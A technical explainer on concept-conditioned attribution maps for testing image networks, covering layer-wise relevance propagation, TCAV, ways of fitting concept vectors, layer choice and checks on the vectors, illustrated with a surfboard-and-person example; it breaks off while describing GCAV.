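# Concept-conditioned attribution maps for testing neural networks

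## What a concept-conditioned attribution map shows

A concept-conditioned attribution map is an overlay on an input image. It scores each pixel by how much it contributed to one output of a neural network through one human-understandable property, such as "wheel" or "striped". These maps come from explainable AI, the field that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. Engineers use them mainly for testing. They name a property in advance and check whether the network relied on it in a particular case.

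An object detector, a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them, may correctly label someone on a beach as "person" with a high score when there is a surfboard beside them. A tester may still want to know whether the surfboard raised that score, since a detector that relies on surfboards could give people lower scores on a road, where there are none. Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) examined such cases in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* and found that surfboards did contribute to "person" detections.

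### What an ordinary attribution map leaves open

Explanations of neural networks are roughly either local, covering one prediction on one input, or global, covering what the model has learned over a whole class or data set. The ordinary attribution map (also called a saliency map or heatmap) is local because it gives every pixel in one input a score for or against one chosen output. For the beach photograph, it would mark much of the person's body and perhaps part of the board.

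Positive scores on the board are only weak evidence that the network registered a surfboard. Those pixels may also count because a hand grips the board's edge or because its outline resembles a limb. An attribution map adds all such contributions together. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a superposition of many processes inside the model. In one of the paper's examples, the network recognises a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The map highlights the bird's head, above all the black eye and a red stripe, but does not show whether colour or shape was decisive.

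People also read these maps badly. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained several networks on pictures with a caption written in the image, such as a cab with the word "cab" below it. Some networks came to depend on the object and others on the caption. The researchers then showed 50 people saliency maps from one network of each kind and asked which cue the network used. Only 52% answered correctly, about what guessing would give, according to a later review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022). The object and the caption were in different parts of the picture, so the task was easier than one in which two cues share the same pixels. Attribution methods have improved since then, but *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) makes the same criticism of saliency maps for current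 driving models, that they identify where a model focuses but not what it represents there.

### Layers, activations and relevance

To study a concept such as a surfboard instead of a patch of pixels, the tester has to look inside the network. An image network computes its output in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. In a convolutional layer, the activations form one spatial grid per channel. Each channel responds to some pattern, and each cell of its grid corresponds to a region of the image. A layer with 512 channels on a 20 by 20 grid therefore produces 204,800 activations for one image. The layer's latent space is the space of all values these activations could take.

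The tester picks one layer and cuts the network there:

f(x) = h(g(x))

Here x is the image, g is the part of the network from the pixels up to the chosen layer, and h is the part from that layer to the output. If no connection bypasses the layer, the "person" score depends on the photograph only through the layer's activations, g(x), so anything the surfboard contributed to the score must be present in them. A concept vector v is a direction in this latent space that represents "surfboard". It comes from comparing the activations for images with and without surfboards.

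The other ingredient is a way of dividing up the output score. Bach, Binder and colleagues, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, published one in 2015 that many concept-conditioned maps still use. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output, where the relevance is simply the score itself, and works backwards one layer at a time. Its basic rule is

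R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

where neuron i feeds neurons j in the next layer, z_ij is what i contributed to j (the activation of i times the weight of the connection), and z_j is the sum of all contributions to j. Each neuron thus hands its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to what they supplied.

Suppose that the output score is 4 and that three neurons contributed 3, 2 and −1 to it. These contributions are the neurons' relevances. If the neuron with relevance 3 was activated by two inputs that supplied 0.5 and 1.5, the inputs receive a quarter and three quarters of its relevance, or 0.75 and 2.25. An input that feeds several neurons adds up its shares. Repeating this process down to the pixels produces the attribution map, where positive relevance marks evidence for the output and negative relevance evidence against it.

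The relevances in the example sum to 4 in every layer. This property, called conservation, lets a tester treat each relevance as a share of the score. Practical versions of LRP conserve relevance only approximately, because the basic rule fails when z_j is zero and has to be adjusted.

A map can satisfy conservation and still misdescribe the network, as Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample. If the score were distributed in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, the three neurons above would receive 2, 1.33 and 0.67. These still sum to 4, but the last neuron gets a positive share even though it worked against the output.

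### What a class-wide concept test leaves open

Kim and colleagues approached the matter from the global side with TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. For an image x and a class k, they take the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h_k(g(x)) · v

S(x) is the rate at which the class score changes when the activations move a very small step along the concept vector. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. If "surfboard" had a TCAV score of 0.8 for "person", moving the activations slightly towards "surfboard" would raise the person score in 80% of the images labelled "person".

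The beach photograph may belong to the 80% or to the remaining 20%. A tester could look up the photograph's S(x), but that is a single number for the whole image and doesn't indicate a location within it. The TCAV score also discards magnitude because it uses only the sign of the derivative. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "grass" and "dimples", which could have identical TCAV scores for the class "golf ball" even if one contributed far more to the prediction.

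A further difficulty, which matters more for the surfboard, is that a derivative measures sensitivity, or how the score would respond to a change, rather than how much of the present score the concept supplied. This difference is greatest where h is linear, as it is when the chosen layer sits just before the output. The derivative is then the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, and photographs without a surfboard count as much as photographs with one. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) explains how LRP differs using two conditions for relevance: the classifier reacts to the feature, and the feature is present. LRP considers both, while sensitivity analysis considers only the reaction.

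The attribution map shows where relevance falls in the image but doesn't link it to a concept, while the TCAV score is specific to a concept but doesn't measure where the concept matters or how much. Even together, they don't establish that the concept accounts for the relevance at a given location. For example, the map can show relevance on a surfboard and the TCAV score for "surfboard" can be high, even though the board's pixels contributed to the detection for some other reason.

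### Presence, detection and use

Much of the confusion about such maps comes from running together three separate questions:

- Presence: is there a surfboard in the image?
- Detection: does the chosen layer register a surfboard?
- Use: does this particular "person" score depend on what the layer registered?

A human annotator shows that the board is present by outlining it. To test whether the network detects it, the tester compares the activations at each grid cell with the concept vector, which gives a concept map. This map does not depend on the output class, so it would look the same whether the tester was asking about "person", "dog" or "surfboard".

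A layer may appear to detect a concept that is absent, or miss one that is present, because a vector trained on pictures of the concept may respond to something that often appears with it. In *Probing the Probes*, a 2025 study, a vector for "building" responded strongly to the upper-left corner of an image. The study suggests, but doesn't claim to have shown, that the vector was responding to sky. A surfboard vector could similarly respond to waves, so the layer would appear to detect a surfboard in a picture of empty sea.

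There is better evidence that a network can detect a concept without using it. *Why Fake?* (Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, 2026) extracted 16 concepts from a later layer of a network that classifies faces as real or manipulated. Four of them had a negligible effect on the output. One of these four, which overlapped most with the image background, scored 0.03 for its influence on the verdict "fake", while a concept located around the mouth scored 0.97. Both appear in the concept maps. The scores cover a whole test set, so the network could still have relied on the background in individual pictures, but they show that a clear concept map is not evidence of influence.

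The two kinds of map need not look different, however. *FaCT* (2025) used a model whose output score is an exact sum of concept contributions, and compared maps of where a concept was active with maps of where it contributed. The two could not be told apart by eye. Maps with the same shape can look alike even when their values differ greatly, especially if software rescales each map to full brightness before display. A tester who wants to know how much the model uses a concept therefore needs the values as well as the picture.

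A concept-conditioned map shows whether the network uses a concept to compute its output. Motzkus and colleagues' version, global-to-local Concept Attribution (glCA), runs LRP backwards from the "person" score to the chosen layer. There it keeps only the relevance in the direction of the concept vector, then uses LRP to propagate that relevance to the pixels. Positive scores on the board mean that the board contributed to the layer's surfboard encoding and that this encoding contributed to the "person" score.

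Relevance accounts for the score the network gave. Measuring what the score would have been without the board requires actually changing the image or the activations. An empty map could mean either that the detection did not use the concept or that the vector does not cover this instance of it. Motzkus and colleagues suspect the second explanation for some wheels, since a vector that captures a medium-sized bicycle wheel seen from the side can miss the small wheels of an office chair.

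### How the method developed

Combining the local and global approaches is an idea about as old as the concept vector. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, split a class score into contributions from labelled concepts and drew a heatmap for each. For a picture of a topiary garden, "hedge" accounted for about 21% of the score, and no concept explained about 46% of it. TCAV was published at a conference the same year and became the better-known use of concept vectors. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, computed how strongly each pixel affects the match between an image's encoding and a concept vector, which locates the concept but involves no prediction. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and colleagues released in 2022 and published in a journal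 in 2023, explains predictions by restricting LRP to single channels, but a person must work out what each channel stands for. In 2024, glCA replaced the channel with a concept vector that the tester defines, and Visual-TCAV combined a concept map with a different attribution method, Integrated Gradients, to estimate how much a concept contributed to a prediction. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, multiply a concept map by LRP relevance and find the concepts automatically, though their localised maps work only for convolutional networks and not for vision transformers, the other main type of image model.

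That restriction matters for driving, the intended application of glCA. Motzkus and colleagues tested two convolutional detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN. Two years later, Motzkus and Bernhard studied transformer-based driving systems, in which a single model turns camera images into a planned trajectory. They took their concepts from a sparse autoencoder (a small network that represents activations with a few active units), but still traced those concepts back to regions of the camera image.

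### The order of a test

For the surfboard, and for any other concept that the tester can name beforehand, the work runs in this order:

1. Define the concept by collecting images with and without surfboards, with outlines of the boards where possible.
2. Choose a layer and compute a concept vector from its activations.
3. Check the vector on images that played no part in making it, including boards of unusual size or angle and beaches without boards.
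4. Choose the starting output. It may be the score of one detected person, of several objects, or of everything the detector reports.
5. Run the backward pass with the concept filter, and record both the map and the share of relevance that lay in the concept's direction.
6. Check the map against the model by removing the highest-scoring pixels and watching whether the person score falls.
7. Repeat the test on many images, since one beach photograph cannot establish a habit, and decide what the pattern is worth as evidence about the detector's safety.

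## Turning a concept into a vector

To obtain a concept vector, the tester runs the images with and without surfboards through the network up to the chosen layer and records the activations. A fitting rule then reduces the two sets of activations to one direction. Researchers have published several such rules, which need different labels and can give quite different directions for the same images. Every later step of the test depends on the resulting direction.

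### Positive and negative examples

Kim and colleagues define a concept by example images alone. The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's output classes, and the images don't have to come from the network's training data. A tester can therefore define "fin" or "wetsuit" for a detector that has no such label.

The negatives shape the vector as much as the positives do. Kim and colleagues mostly used random photographs as negatives. For "surfboard", these might show streets, rooms and animals, so the vector could represent sand, waves and open sky as well as boards. Using photographs of beaches without boards removes most of these differences, provided that they also show people. Otherwise the vector will partly represent a person standing on sand, which would spoil a test of whether boards raise the "person" score.

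Negatives from the same scenes are harder to collect, and they narrow what the vector represents. A direction that separates boards from empty beaches may do poorly at separating a board on a car roof from the car. Kim and colleagues narrow the vector deliberately in what they call relative CAVs. To represent "striped", for example, they use dotted and meshed textures as negatives, so that the vector excludes whatever the three textures have in common.

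Published work uses few images. For some of their concepts, Kim and colleagues used a search engine to collect 30 images each. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) used 60 concept images and 60 random ones in *FastCAV*. When they varied both numbers together on three networks, the vectors separated new images well with about 60 or more of each, and they recommend that as a minimum. Their concepts were textures, which fill most of a picture, so a small object seen from many angles may well need more images.

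### One weight per channel

In a layer with 512 channels on a 20 by 20 grid, Kim and colleagues give each activation its own weight, so a board on the left of the picture involves different weights from a board on the right. Motzkus and colleagues instead average each channel over the grid positions, which leaves 512 weights, one per channel. The vector then doesn't depend on where the concept appears, and it requires much less computation.

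But averaging dilutes small concepts. If a board covers 4 of the 400 grid cells, its effect on the average is a hundredth of its effect in those cells, and the other 396 cells add whatever else is in the scene. Outlines of the concept avoid this because the tester can use them to fit the weights cell by cell.

### Classifier and pattern

The original concept activation vector is a by-product of a linear classifier, usually a support vector machine (SVM). Write a for the activations of one example and t for its label, +1 with the concept and −1 without it. If a flat boundary can separate the two sets, the SVM looks for the one with the widest margin:

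minimise ‖v‖² subject to t · (v · a + b) ≥ 1 for every example

The vector v is perpendicular to this boundary, and b sets the boundary's position. When the two sets overlap, the software allows some examples on the wrong side but applies a penalty, whose size the tester has to set. Logistic, ridge and lasso regression are common alternatives that also weight the channels to predict the label.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, which appeared at a conference in 2025, turn the prediction round. Their pattern CAV predicts the activations from the label:

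v = cov(a, t) / var(t)

Each channel's entry is the slope of a line fitted to that channel's activation against the label. The slope measures how much the activation changes when the concept appears, and computing it requires no tuning.

With yes-or-no labels the result is simpler still. Let t be 1 or 0, let p be the share of positives, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average activations with and without the concept. The covariance is then p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) and the variance is p(1 − p), which leaves

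v = m₁ − m₀

The pattern CAV is therefore the difference of means. The covariance form would also work with graded labels, such as the share of the picture a board covers, but Pahde and colleagues leave these to future research.

### Why the better classifier can be the worse direction

A layer with two channels is enough to show how the rules diverge. Suppose that its activations are

a = t(1, 0) + d(1, 1)

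where t is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and d is +1 or −1 with equal chance, whatever t is. The concept adds 1 to the first channel and nothing to the second, so its true direction is (1, 0). The term d stands for something unrelated, such as the brightness of the scene, that moves both channels together. Pahde and colleagues call this a distractor. Four combinations are possible:

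| Concept | d | Activations | Score along (1, −1) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | +1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Absent | −1 | (−1, −1) | 0 | −1 |
| Present | +1 | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Present | −1 | (0, −1) | 1 | 0 |

The widest-margin classifier has the direction (1, −1). Every image with the concept scores 1 along it and every image without scores 0, so it separates them perfectly. The difference of means is (1, 0), the true direction. The two groups' scores interleave along that direction, and the best threshold classifies only three of the four cases correctly, or 75%.

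The classifier gives weight to the second channel because that channel contains only the distractor d, which is unrelated to the concept. Subtracting it from the first channel, which contains t + d, leaves t. With weights (1, w), the distractor contributes d(1 + w) to the score, which is zero at w = −1. Pahde and colleagues prove more generally that when two weight vectors separate the groups' average scores equally, logistic regression and SVMs tend to favour the one along which the activations vary less, even if it points away from the concept.

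The resulting vector detects the concept well but is misleading as a description of what the concept adds to the layer. If the rest of the network simply outputs the second channel, the concept cannot affect the output. But the derivative of the output along (1, −1) is −1 for every image, so TCAV would wrongly indicate that the concept always lowers the output. The derivative along (1, 0) is 0, as it should be.

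Motzkus and colleagues kept only concepts that a classifier could recognise with more than 85% accuracy. In the example above, this threshold would accept the misleading direction and reject the true one. High accuracy is evidence that the layer contains information about the concept, but the vector may still point in a different direction from the concept.

The difference of means gets the direction right only because d is unrelated to the concept. Suppose d is +1 in three quarters of the images with the concept and in one quarter of those without, as might happen if the concept is surfboards and d marks waves. The average of d is then 0.5 in the first group and −0.5 in the second, so the difference of means becomes (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1), which includes a contribution from the distractor. If d and the concept always occur together, both rules give (3, 2), and no fitting rule can separate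 the two from such data. Using different negatives can make them separable, which is the main argument for including images of beaches without surfboards.

### Evidence from trained networks

To measure the divergence in real networks, Pahde and colleagues needed concepts with known directions. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a set of 25,331 skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the images from one age group in a set of 12,611 hand X-rays. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, while all other parts varied at random. For each image, they could then compute the activations with and without the concept and take the difference as the true direction.

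They compared the vectors with these differences by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In VGG16, an older convolutional network, the pattern CAV was closer to the true direction than the SVM's vector at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three data sets, while the SVM separated the images better. This is the same trade-off as in the two-channel example. The measure somewhat favours the pattern CAV, because an average of with-and-without differences is itself a difference of means, so experiments that use the vectors are a fairer comparison.

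One of these used the birds, whose classes differ only in the class-defining part. A classifier has to rely on that part, so TCAV scores should lie far from 0.5, the value that indicates no influence. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern CAV's average distance from that value over the ten classes was 0.5, the largest possible, and the classifier CAVs' averages were smaller. For wings in VGG16, the SVM's vector gave many small negative sensitivities in irrelevant parts of the picture, which together outweighed the positive sensitivity on the wing. In ResNet18, where the sensitivity spread over the entire 7 by 7 grid, all the vectors reached the maximum distance.

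In the other experiment, Pahde and colleagues tried to cure networks of the timestamp and brightness shortcuts. They continued training with a penalty on the squared derivative of the output along the concept vector. If the vector misses the shortcut's direction, the penalty falls on something else and the network goes on using the shortcut. They then added the timestamp or the extra brightness to every test image and measured accuracy:

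| Network | Shortcut | Uncorrected | Best of four classifier CAVs | Pattern CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Timestamp | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet18 | Timestamp | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| VGG16 | Brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18 | Brightness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The pattern CAV did better in five of the six cases, by a very large margin for timestamps in VGG16. The exception was brightness in ResNet18, where Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals correlate with the brightness direction. For timestamps in VGG16, LRP assigned 62% of the relevance to the timestamp before correction, 54% after correction with the best classifier CAV, and 26% after correction with the pattern CAV. The correction sometimes reduced accuracy on clean images. In ResNet18,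 accuracy on skin photographs without timestamps fell from 0.84 to 0.76.

Results are weaker for artefacts that were already in the skin photographs. With plasters ("band-aids") pasted onto the test images, the pattern CAV raised VGG16's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.79, and the best classifier CAVs raised it to 0.78. ResNet18's accuracy didn't change, and EfficientNet-B0's fell slightly with the pattern CAV, from 0.82 to 0.79, though neither network had relied much on plasters to begin with.

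### The cost of fitting many vectors

Testers rarely fit only one vector. Even a random set of images yields some direction, so Kim and colleagues refit each concept against fresh random negatives, typically 500 times, and check that the TCAV scores agree. With large modern networks this becomes slow. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a shortcut, FastCAV, which points from the average of all the activations to the average of the positives:

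v ∝ m₁ − m_all

Since m_all = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀, the difference m₁ − m_all equals (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀). FastCAV therefore has the same direction as the difference of means, which is also the direction of the pattern CAV for yes-or-no labels, although the two groups of researchers arrived at it for different reasons.

FastCAV was about 46 times faster than an SVM on average across eight networks. In a late layer of the vision transformer EVA-02-L/14, with about a million activations, FastCAV computed one vector in 6.1 seconds, while the SVM took 252. At those speeds, refitting a single concept 500 times would take about 51 minutes instead of 35 hours. The speedup matters less if the tester has already averaged the activations down to a few hundred channels.

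Schmalwasser and colleagues also report that FastCAV and the SVM largely agree, which seems to contradict Pahde and colleagues. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors was between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the network. That still corresponds to angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees, against 45 degrees in the two-channel example. Some agreement is expected in their setting because, with 120 images and hundreds of thousands of activations, most of the images help to fix the SVM's boundary, which brings the result closer to a comparison of averages. The two rules give exactly the same direction if the activations within each group have the same spread in every direction. A strong distractor makes the spread uneven, and the directions then differ. Schmalwasser and colleagues had no known true direction to compare with, so the agreement doesn't show that either vector was right.

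### Fitting to outlines

All these rules use one label per image. Net2Vec, which Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2018, uses outlines of the concept. It combines the channels at each grid cell p into a predicted mask:

M_p = σ(Σ_k w_k · a_kp)

Here a_kp is the activation of channel k at cell p, w_k is the channel's weight, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. To reduce noise, the method keeps only the highest 0.5% of activations. It then adjusts the weights to minimise the cross-entropy between the predicted mask and the annotator's outline L:

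−[L_p · log M_p + (1 − L_p) · log(1 − M_p)], averaged over cells and images

The second term penalises any response outside the outline, so the sand and water around a surfboard serve as negative examples and no separate set of empty beach images is needed. The weights form the concept vector, and since there is one per channel, no averaging is necessary.

The fitting rule uses outlines to locate the concept, but the channels it selects may not respond to the concept as a person understands it. If every outlined board is white, channels for smooth white surfaces may reproduce the outlines well enough to be selected. Motzkus and colleagues also noticed that Net2Vec favours large instances, which they attribute to the resolution of the masks. A wheel that covers less than one grid cell hardly affects the fit.

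### Concepts that do not fit one direction

A single vector assumes that the instances of a concept look alike to the layer. Office-chair wheels and bicycle wheels suggest otherwise. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *GCPV*, fit a separate vector to each outlined instance and look for groups afterwards. For one instance, their Guided Concept Projection Vector minimises

mean |σ(P) − L| + (‖v‖₁ + ‖v‖₂) / C

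where P is the weighted sum of the channels, enlarged to the size of the image, L is the outline and C is the number of channels. The second part keeps the weights small and pushes those of unhelpful channels towards zero. Hierarchical clustering then groups similar vectors, and the average of each group represents a variant of the concept.

For "car" in the object detector YOLOv5, this produced three groups, for near, medium and distant cars. When Mikriukov and colleagues clustered cars, buses and trucks together, one group of cars contained pickup trucks, which the training data label as trucks. A single vector for "car" would have hidden both results. In one layer of YOLOv5, the averaged vectors also reproduced the outlines better than Net2Vec in six of seven categories. Their overlap with the annotated area, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.02 to 0.20 higher in those six and 0.01 lower in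 the seventh.

The method also works with labels less precise than outlines. When Mikriukov and colleagues replaced the outlines with plain boxes, the share of vectors that fell in a group dominated by their own category dropped only from 90% to 85%. However, the method requires a separate optimisation for every instance, and they left out objects that covered less than 2.5% of the image. Distant pedestrians would often fall below that limit.

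In 2022, Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar replaced the single direction with Concept Activation Regions, which are designed for concepts that no flat boundary can separate. Suppose images with the concept produce the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and images without it produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line divides the two groups. Both averages are (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and has no direction. A radial kernel, a function that is large for nearby points and falls off with distance, can still separate them. The tester uses it to measure how densely the concept examples lie around a new activation, and counts the image as inside the region if the density is high.

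The drawback of this flexibility for concept-conditioned maps is that a region has no single direction onto which relevance could be projected, and Motzkus and colleagues restrict glCA to linear encodings. Crabbé and van der Schaar obtain pixel scores by attributing the density, but these scores concern how the network detects the concept, not how it uses it. For a concept with distinct variants, the vectors of individual groups are more practical because glCA can use each one as a direction.

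| Encoding | Labels needed | Strength | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier CAV | Yes or no per image | Best at recognising whether the concept is present | Tilts away from the concept to cancel distractors; depends on settings and on the scale of the activations |
| Pattern CAV | Yes or no per image; graded labels possible in principle | Ignores distractors that are unrelated to the concept | Absorbs whatever accompanies the concept in the examples |
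| Difference of means, including FastCAV | Yes or no per image | Same direction as the pattern CAV for yes-or-no labels; very fast | Same as the pattern CAV |
| Net2Vec | Outlines | Ties the vector to the concept's location | Favours large instances; may match the place without the meaning |
| Guided Concept Projection Vectors | An outline or box per instance | Reveals variants, outliers and confusion between concepts | Slow; unsuited to very small objects |
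| Concept Activation Regions | Yes or no per image | Covers concepts that no flat boundary separates | Gives no direction for filtering relevance |

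## Choosing the layer and testing the vector

A concept vector applies only to the layer whose activations produced it. A tester who fits a surfboard vector in each of ten layers gets ten vectors, which may give different results for the same photograph. The tester therefore has to choose a layer and check that its vector represents surfboards before computing any maps.

### What changes with depth

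Convolutional networks reduce their grids in stages. If each stage halves the grid, a 640 by 640 pixel image becomes 80 by 80 cells after three stages, each 8 pixels wide, and 20 by 20 cells after five, each 32 pixels wide. A wheel 24 pixels wide spans three cells of the finer grid but fills less than one cell of the coarser grid, which it shares with bodywork and road. LRP propagates relevance from either layer back to the pixels, so a map from the later layer doesn't have to look blocky. But the concept filter acts on cells, so it can separate a wheel from the road in the same cell only through differences between channels.

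Early layers have finer grids than later ones but encode few objects. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) illustrated this in *Explaining Explainability* by adjusting a noise image until its activations pointed strongly along a concept vector. For "car" in ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, early layers produced box-like shapes and later layers produced recognisable parts of cars. Accuracy on new images also tended to rise with depth, although a small network recognised colours easily in every layer. An early layer may therefore be enough for "red", but "wheel" probably needs a later one.

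Researchers have made this trade-off differently. Elisha and colleagues use the last convolutional layer of convolutional networks and the sixth layer of vision transformers. Nicolson and colleagues also prefer late layers, but they exclude the last convolutional one because TCAV scores there can only be 0 or 1. glCA doesn't have this problem.

Object detectors complicate the choice of layer. SSD makes predictions from several layers and detects small objects mainly on the finer grids, so a late layer may play no part in detecting a distant pedestrian. A map computed at that layer would then be empty regardless of the concept.

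### Fixing the layer in advance

Motzkus and colleagues found that maps for classifier CAVs and Net2Vec vectors changed considerably from layer to layer. Maps for pattern CAVs changed less but were more scattered. With ten layers to choose from, a tester who expects the map to show a surfboard may well find a layer where it does. Some of the paper's example maps use whichever of three layers suited the concept best, so they illustrate what glCA can achieve rather than what to expect from a layer chosen beforehand.

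The following procedure chooses a layer using labelled images alone:

1. List the layers that every route from the image to the chosen output passes through. Drop those whose cells are larger than the smallest instance that matters.
2. Divide the labelled images into three sets, for fitting the vectors, choosing the layer and making a final check. Keep frames from the same video in the same set, since near-duplicates would inflate the results.
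3. Fit a vector in every remaining layer with the same images and the same rule.
4. Discard layers that miss a threshold fixed beforehand, such as 85% accuracy.
5. Among the rest, take the earliest layer that scores within a few points of the best, because it has the finest grid.
6. Test that layer's vector on the final set. Only then compute maps, both in the chosen layer and in a neighbouring layer that also passed, and report both if they lead to different conclusions.

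### Checks on the vector

Held-out accuracy is the share of new images that the vector classifies correctly. Accuracy on the fitting images means little, because a classifier with more weights than images can usually separate them whatever their labels. Nicolson and colleagues required at least 90%, while the threshold for glCA was 85%. A vector fails this check if its accuracy is near 50% on balanced sets, or if it drops sharply for unusual boards or for beaches without boards. The threshold is unreliable with small test sets. With 40 images, a measured accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

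Even a good pattern CAV may classify poorly, so a tester who plans to use one should still fit a classifier for this check. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee a good map. For classifier CAVs, accuracy did not predict how well glCA's maps picked out the concept.

For Net2Vec, the corresponding measure is intersection over union (IoU) on new images. It divides the area shared by the predicted mask and the annotator's outline by the total area they cover. A low IoU means that the vector responds in the wrong places, but the same position error lowers IoU much more for small objects. If the predicted mask has the right shape but lies one cell too far to the right, the IoU is 2/6, or 0.33, for an object of 2 by 2 cells and 90/110, or 0.82, for one of 10 by 10 cells. Reporting IoU separately for small, medium and large objects prevents good results on large objects from hiding failures on small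 ones.

Refitting shows how much the vector depends on the particular images. The tester draws new samples of positives and negatives, fits the vector again, and compares the results by cosine similarity. If the similarity is low, or the conclusions change from one refit to the next, the images do not determine a stable direction. Nicolson and colleagues fitted 30 vectors per concept but changed only the negatives. Agreement among such vectors does not show whether other photographs of surfboards would have given the same result.

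As a further control, the tester takes two sets of random images, labels one as the concept, and fits a vector as usual, so that the vector represents nothing in particular. Nicolson and colleagues compared the TCAV scores of the concept vectors with those of such random vectors in a two-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread. They counted a concept as meaningful if p was below 0.01. The random vectors' average score, usually close to 0.5, served as the baseline.

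For concept-conditioned maps, the tester can make the same comparison using the share of relevance that lies in each vector's direction. The "surfboard" vector fails if its share is no larger than those of the random vectors. Passing is weak evidence that the vector represents surfboards, since a vector for waves would also pass. To detect that kind of error, the tester must compare the vector with those of related concepts.

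### Entangled concepts

Nicolson and colleagues say a vector is entangled with a second concept if it also separates images with that concept from images without it. To study this, they built Elements, a set of artificial images, each with four objects that vary in colour, shape and texture. The classes are combinations of these properties, such as "striped triangles", so a network can classify accurately only if it uses the right ones.

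They trained networks on three versions of the data. When colours and shapes varied independently, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the vectors showed a small positive similarity. When all triangles were red and all red objects were triangles, the two vectors were almost as similar as vectors refitted for a single concept. The example images followed the same restrictions, so some of this similarity may come from the examples rather than the network.

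In the intermediate version, "red" received a misleadingly high TCAV score for "striped triangles", a class that has nothing to do with colour. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, which could also be green or blue, so it is unlikely to have relied on red. The vector for "red" also partly represented "triangle".

Vectors can also encode the absence of other concepts. Vectors for mutually exclusive colours often had negative similarity, so moving along "red" also meant moving away from "blue" and "green". The relations were less clear in photographs. The vector for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge", and many of the hedge pictures showed a path or road.

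To apply this check to "surfboard", the tester would also fit vectors for "sea", "sand" and "person" and write down the expected similarities before computing them. If the "surfboard" vector is nearly as close to the "sea" vector as to other vectors fitted for "surfboard", a map for "surfboard" can't show which of the two concepts the detector used. The tester should then collect images that separate the concepts, such as boards in garages and seas without boards.

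### Vectors that disagree across layers

Even vectors that pass these checks may not be equivalent in different layers. Let f be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer. Nicolson and colleagues call the vectors v₁ and v₂ consistent if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for the activations a of every input. In other words, adding the concept in the earlier layer must have exactly the effect of adding it in the later one. They prove that this requires f to be linear apart from a part that repeats with period v₁, which is implausible for a trained network.

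A single unit shows the problem. Many networks use the function max(0, a), which replaces negative values with zero. Adding 1 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an input of −3 leaves it at 0, so no single shift in the later layer reproduces both effects.

In ResNet-50, vectors for "striped" from different layers matched each other better than random vectors did, but not exactly. Some mismatch remained even when the researchers optimised the later layer's vector to remove it. They suggest that the vectors represent different components of the same concept.

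TCAV can give contradictory results in different layers. In the Elements network, the score for "cross" indicated a positive influence on "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although held-out accuracy for shapes was above 93% in both. In ResNet-50, "striped" appeared to have a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity. Accuracy was above 96% in all the layers tested, so it could not be used to decide which layer to trust.

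Nicolson and colleagues measured how common such conflicts are by computing |2(s − 0.5)|, where s is the share of layers whose TCAV score exceeded the random baseline. The result is 1 if all layers agree on the direction and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 over 690 combinations of concept and class in Elements, and 0.87 over 96 combinations in ResNet-50. Most layers therefore agreed, but the result was 0.5 or less for 23% of the Elements combinations and 14% of the ResNet-50 combinations, which means at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. The researchers recommend fitting vectors in several layers instead of relying on one.

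### One vector for every layer

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, propose to remove the disagreement. Their Global Concept Activation Vector combines the vectors from all layers in three stages:

1. A separate small network for each layer compresses that layer's vector to a common length.
2. A further network brings the compressed vectors for the same concept closer together, and pushes them away from vectors fitted to random images.
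3. An attention module, which learns how to combine information from the different layers, fuses them into one vector.

Decoders then translate the fused vector back into each layer, where the tester can compute TCAV scores as usual.

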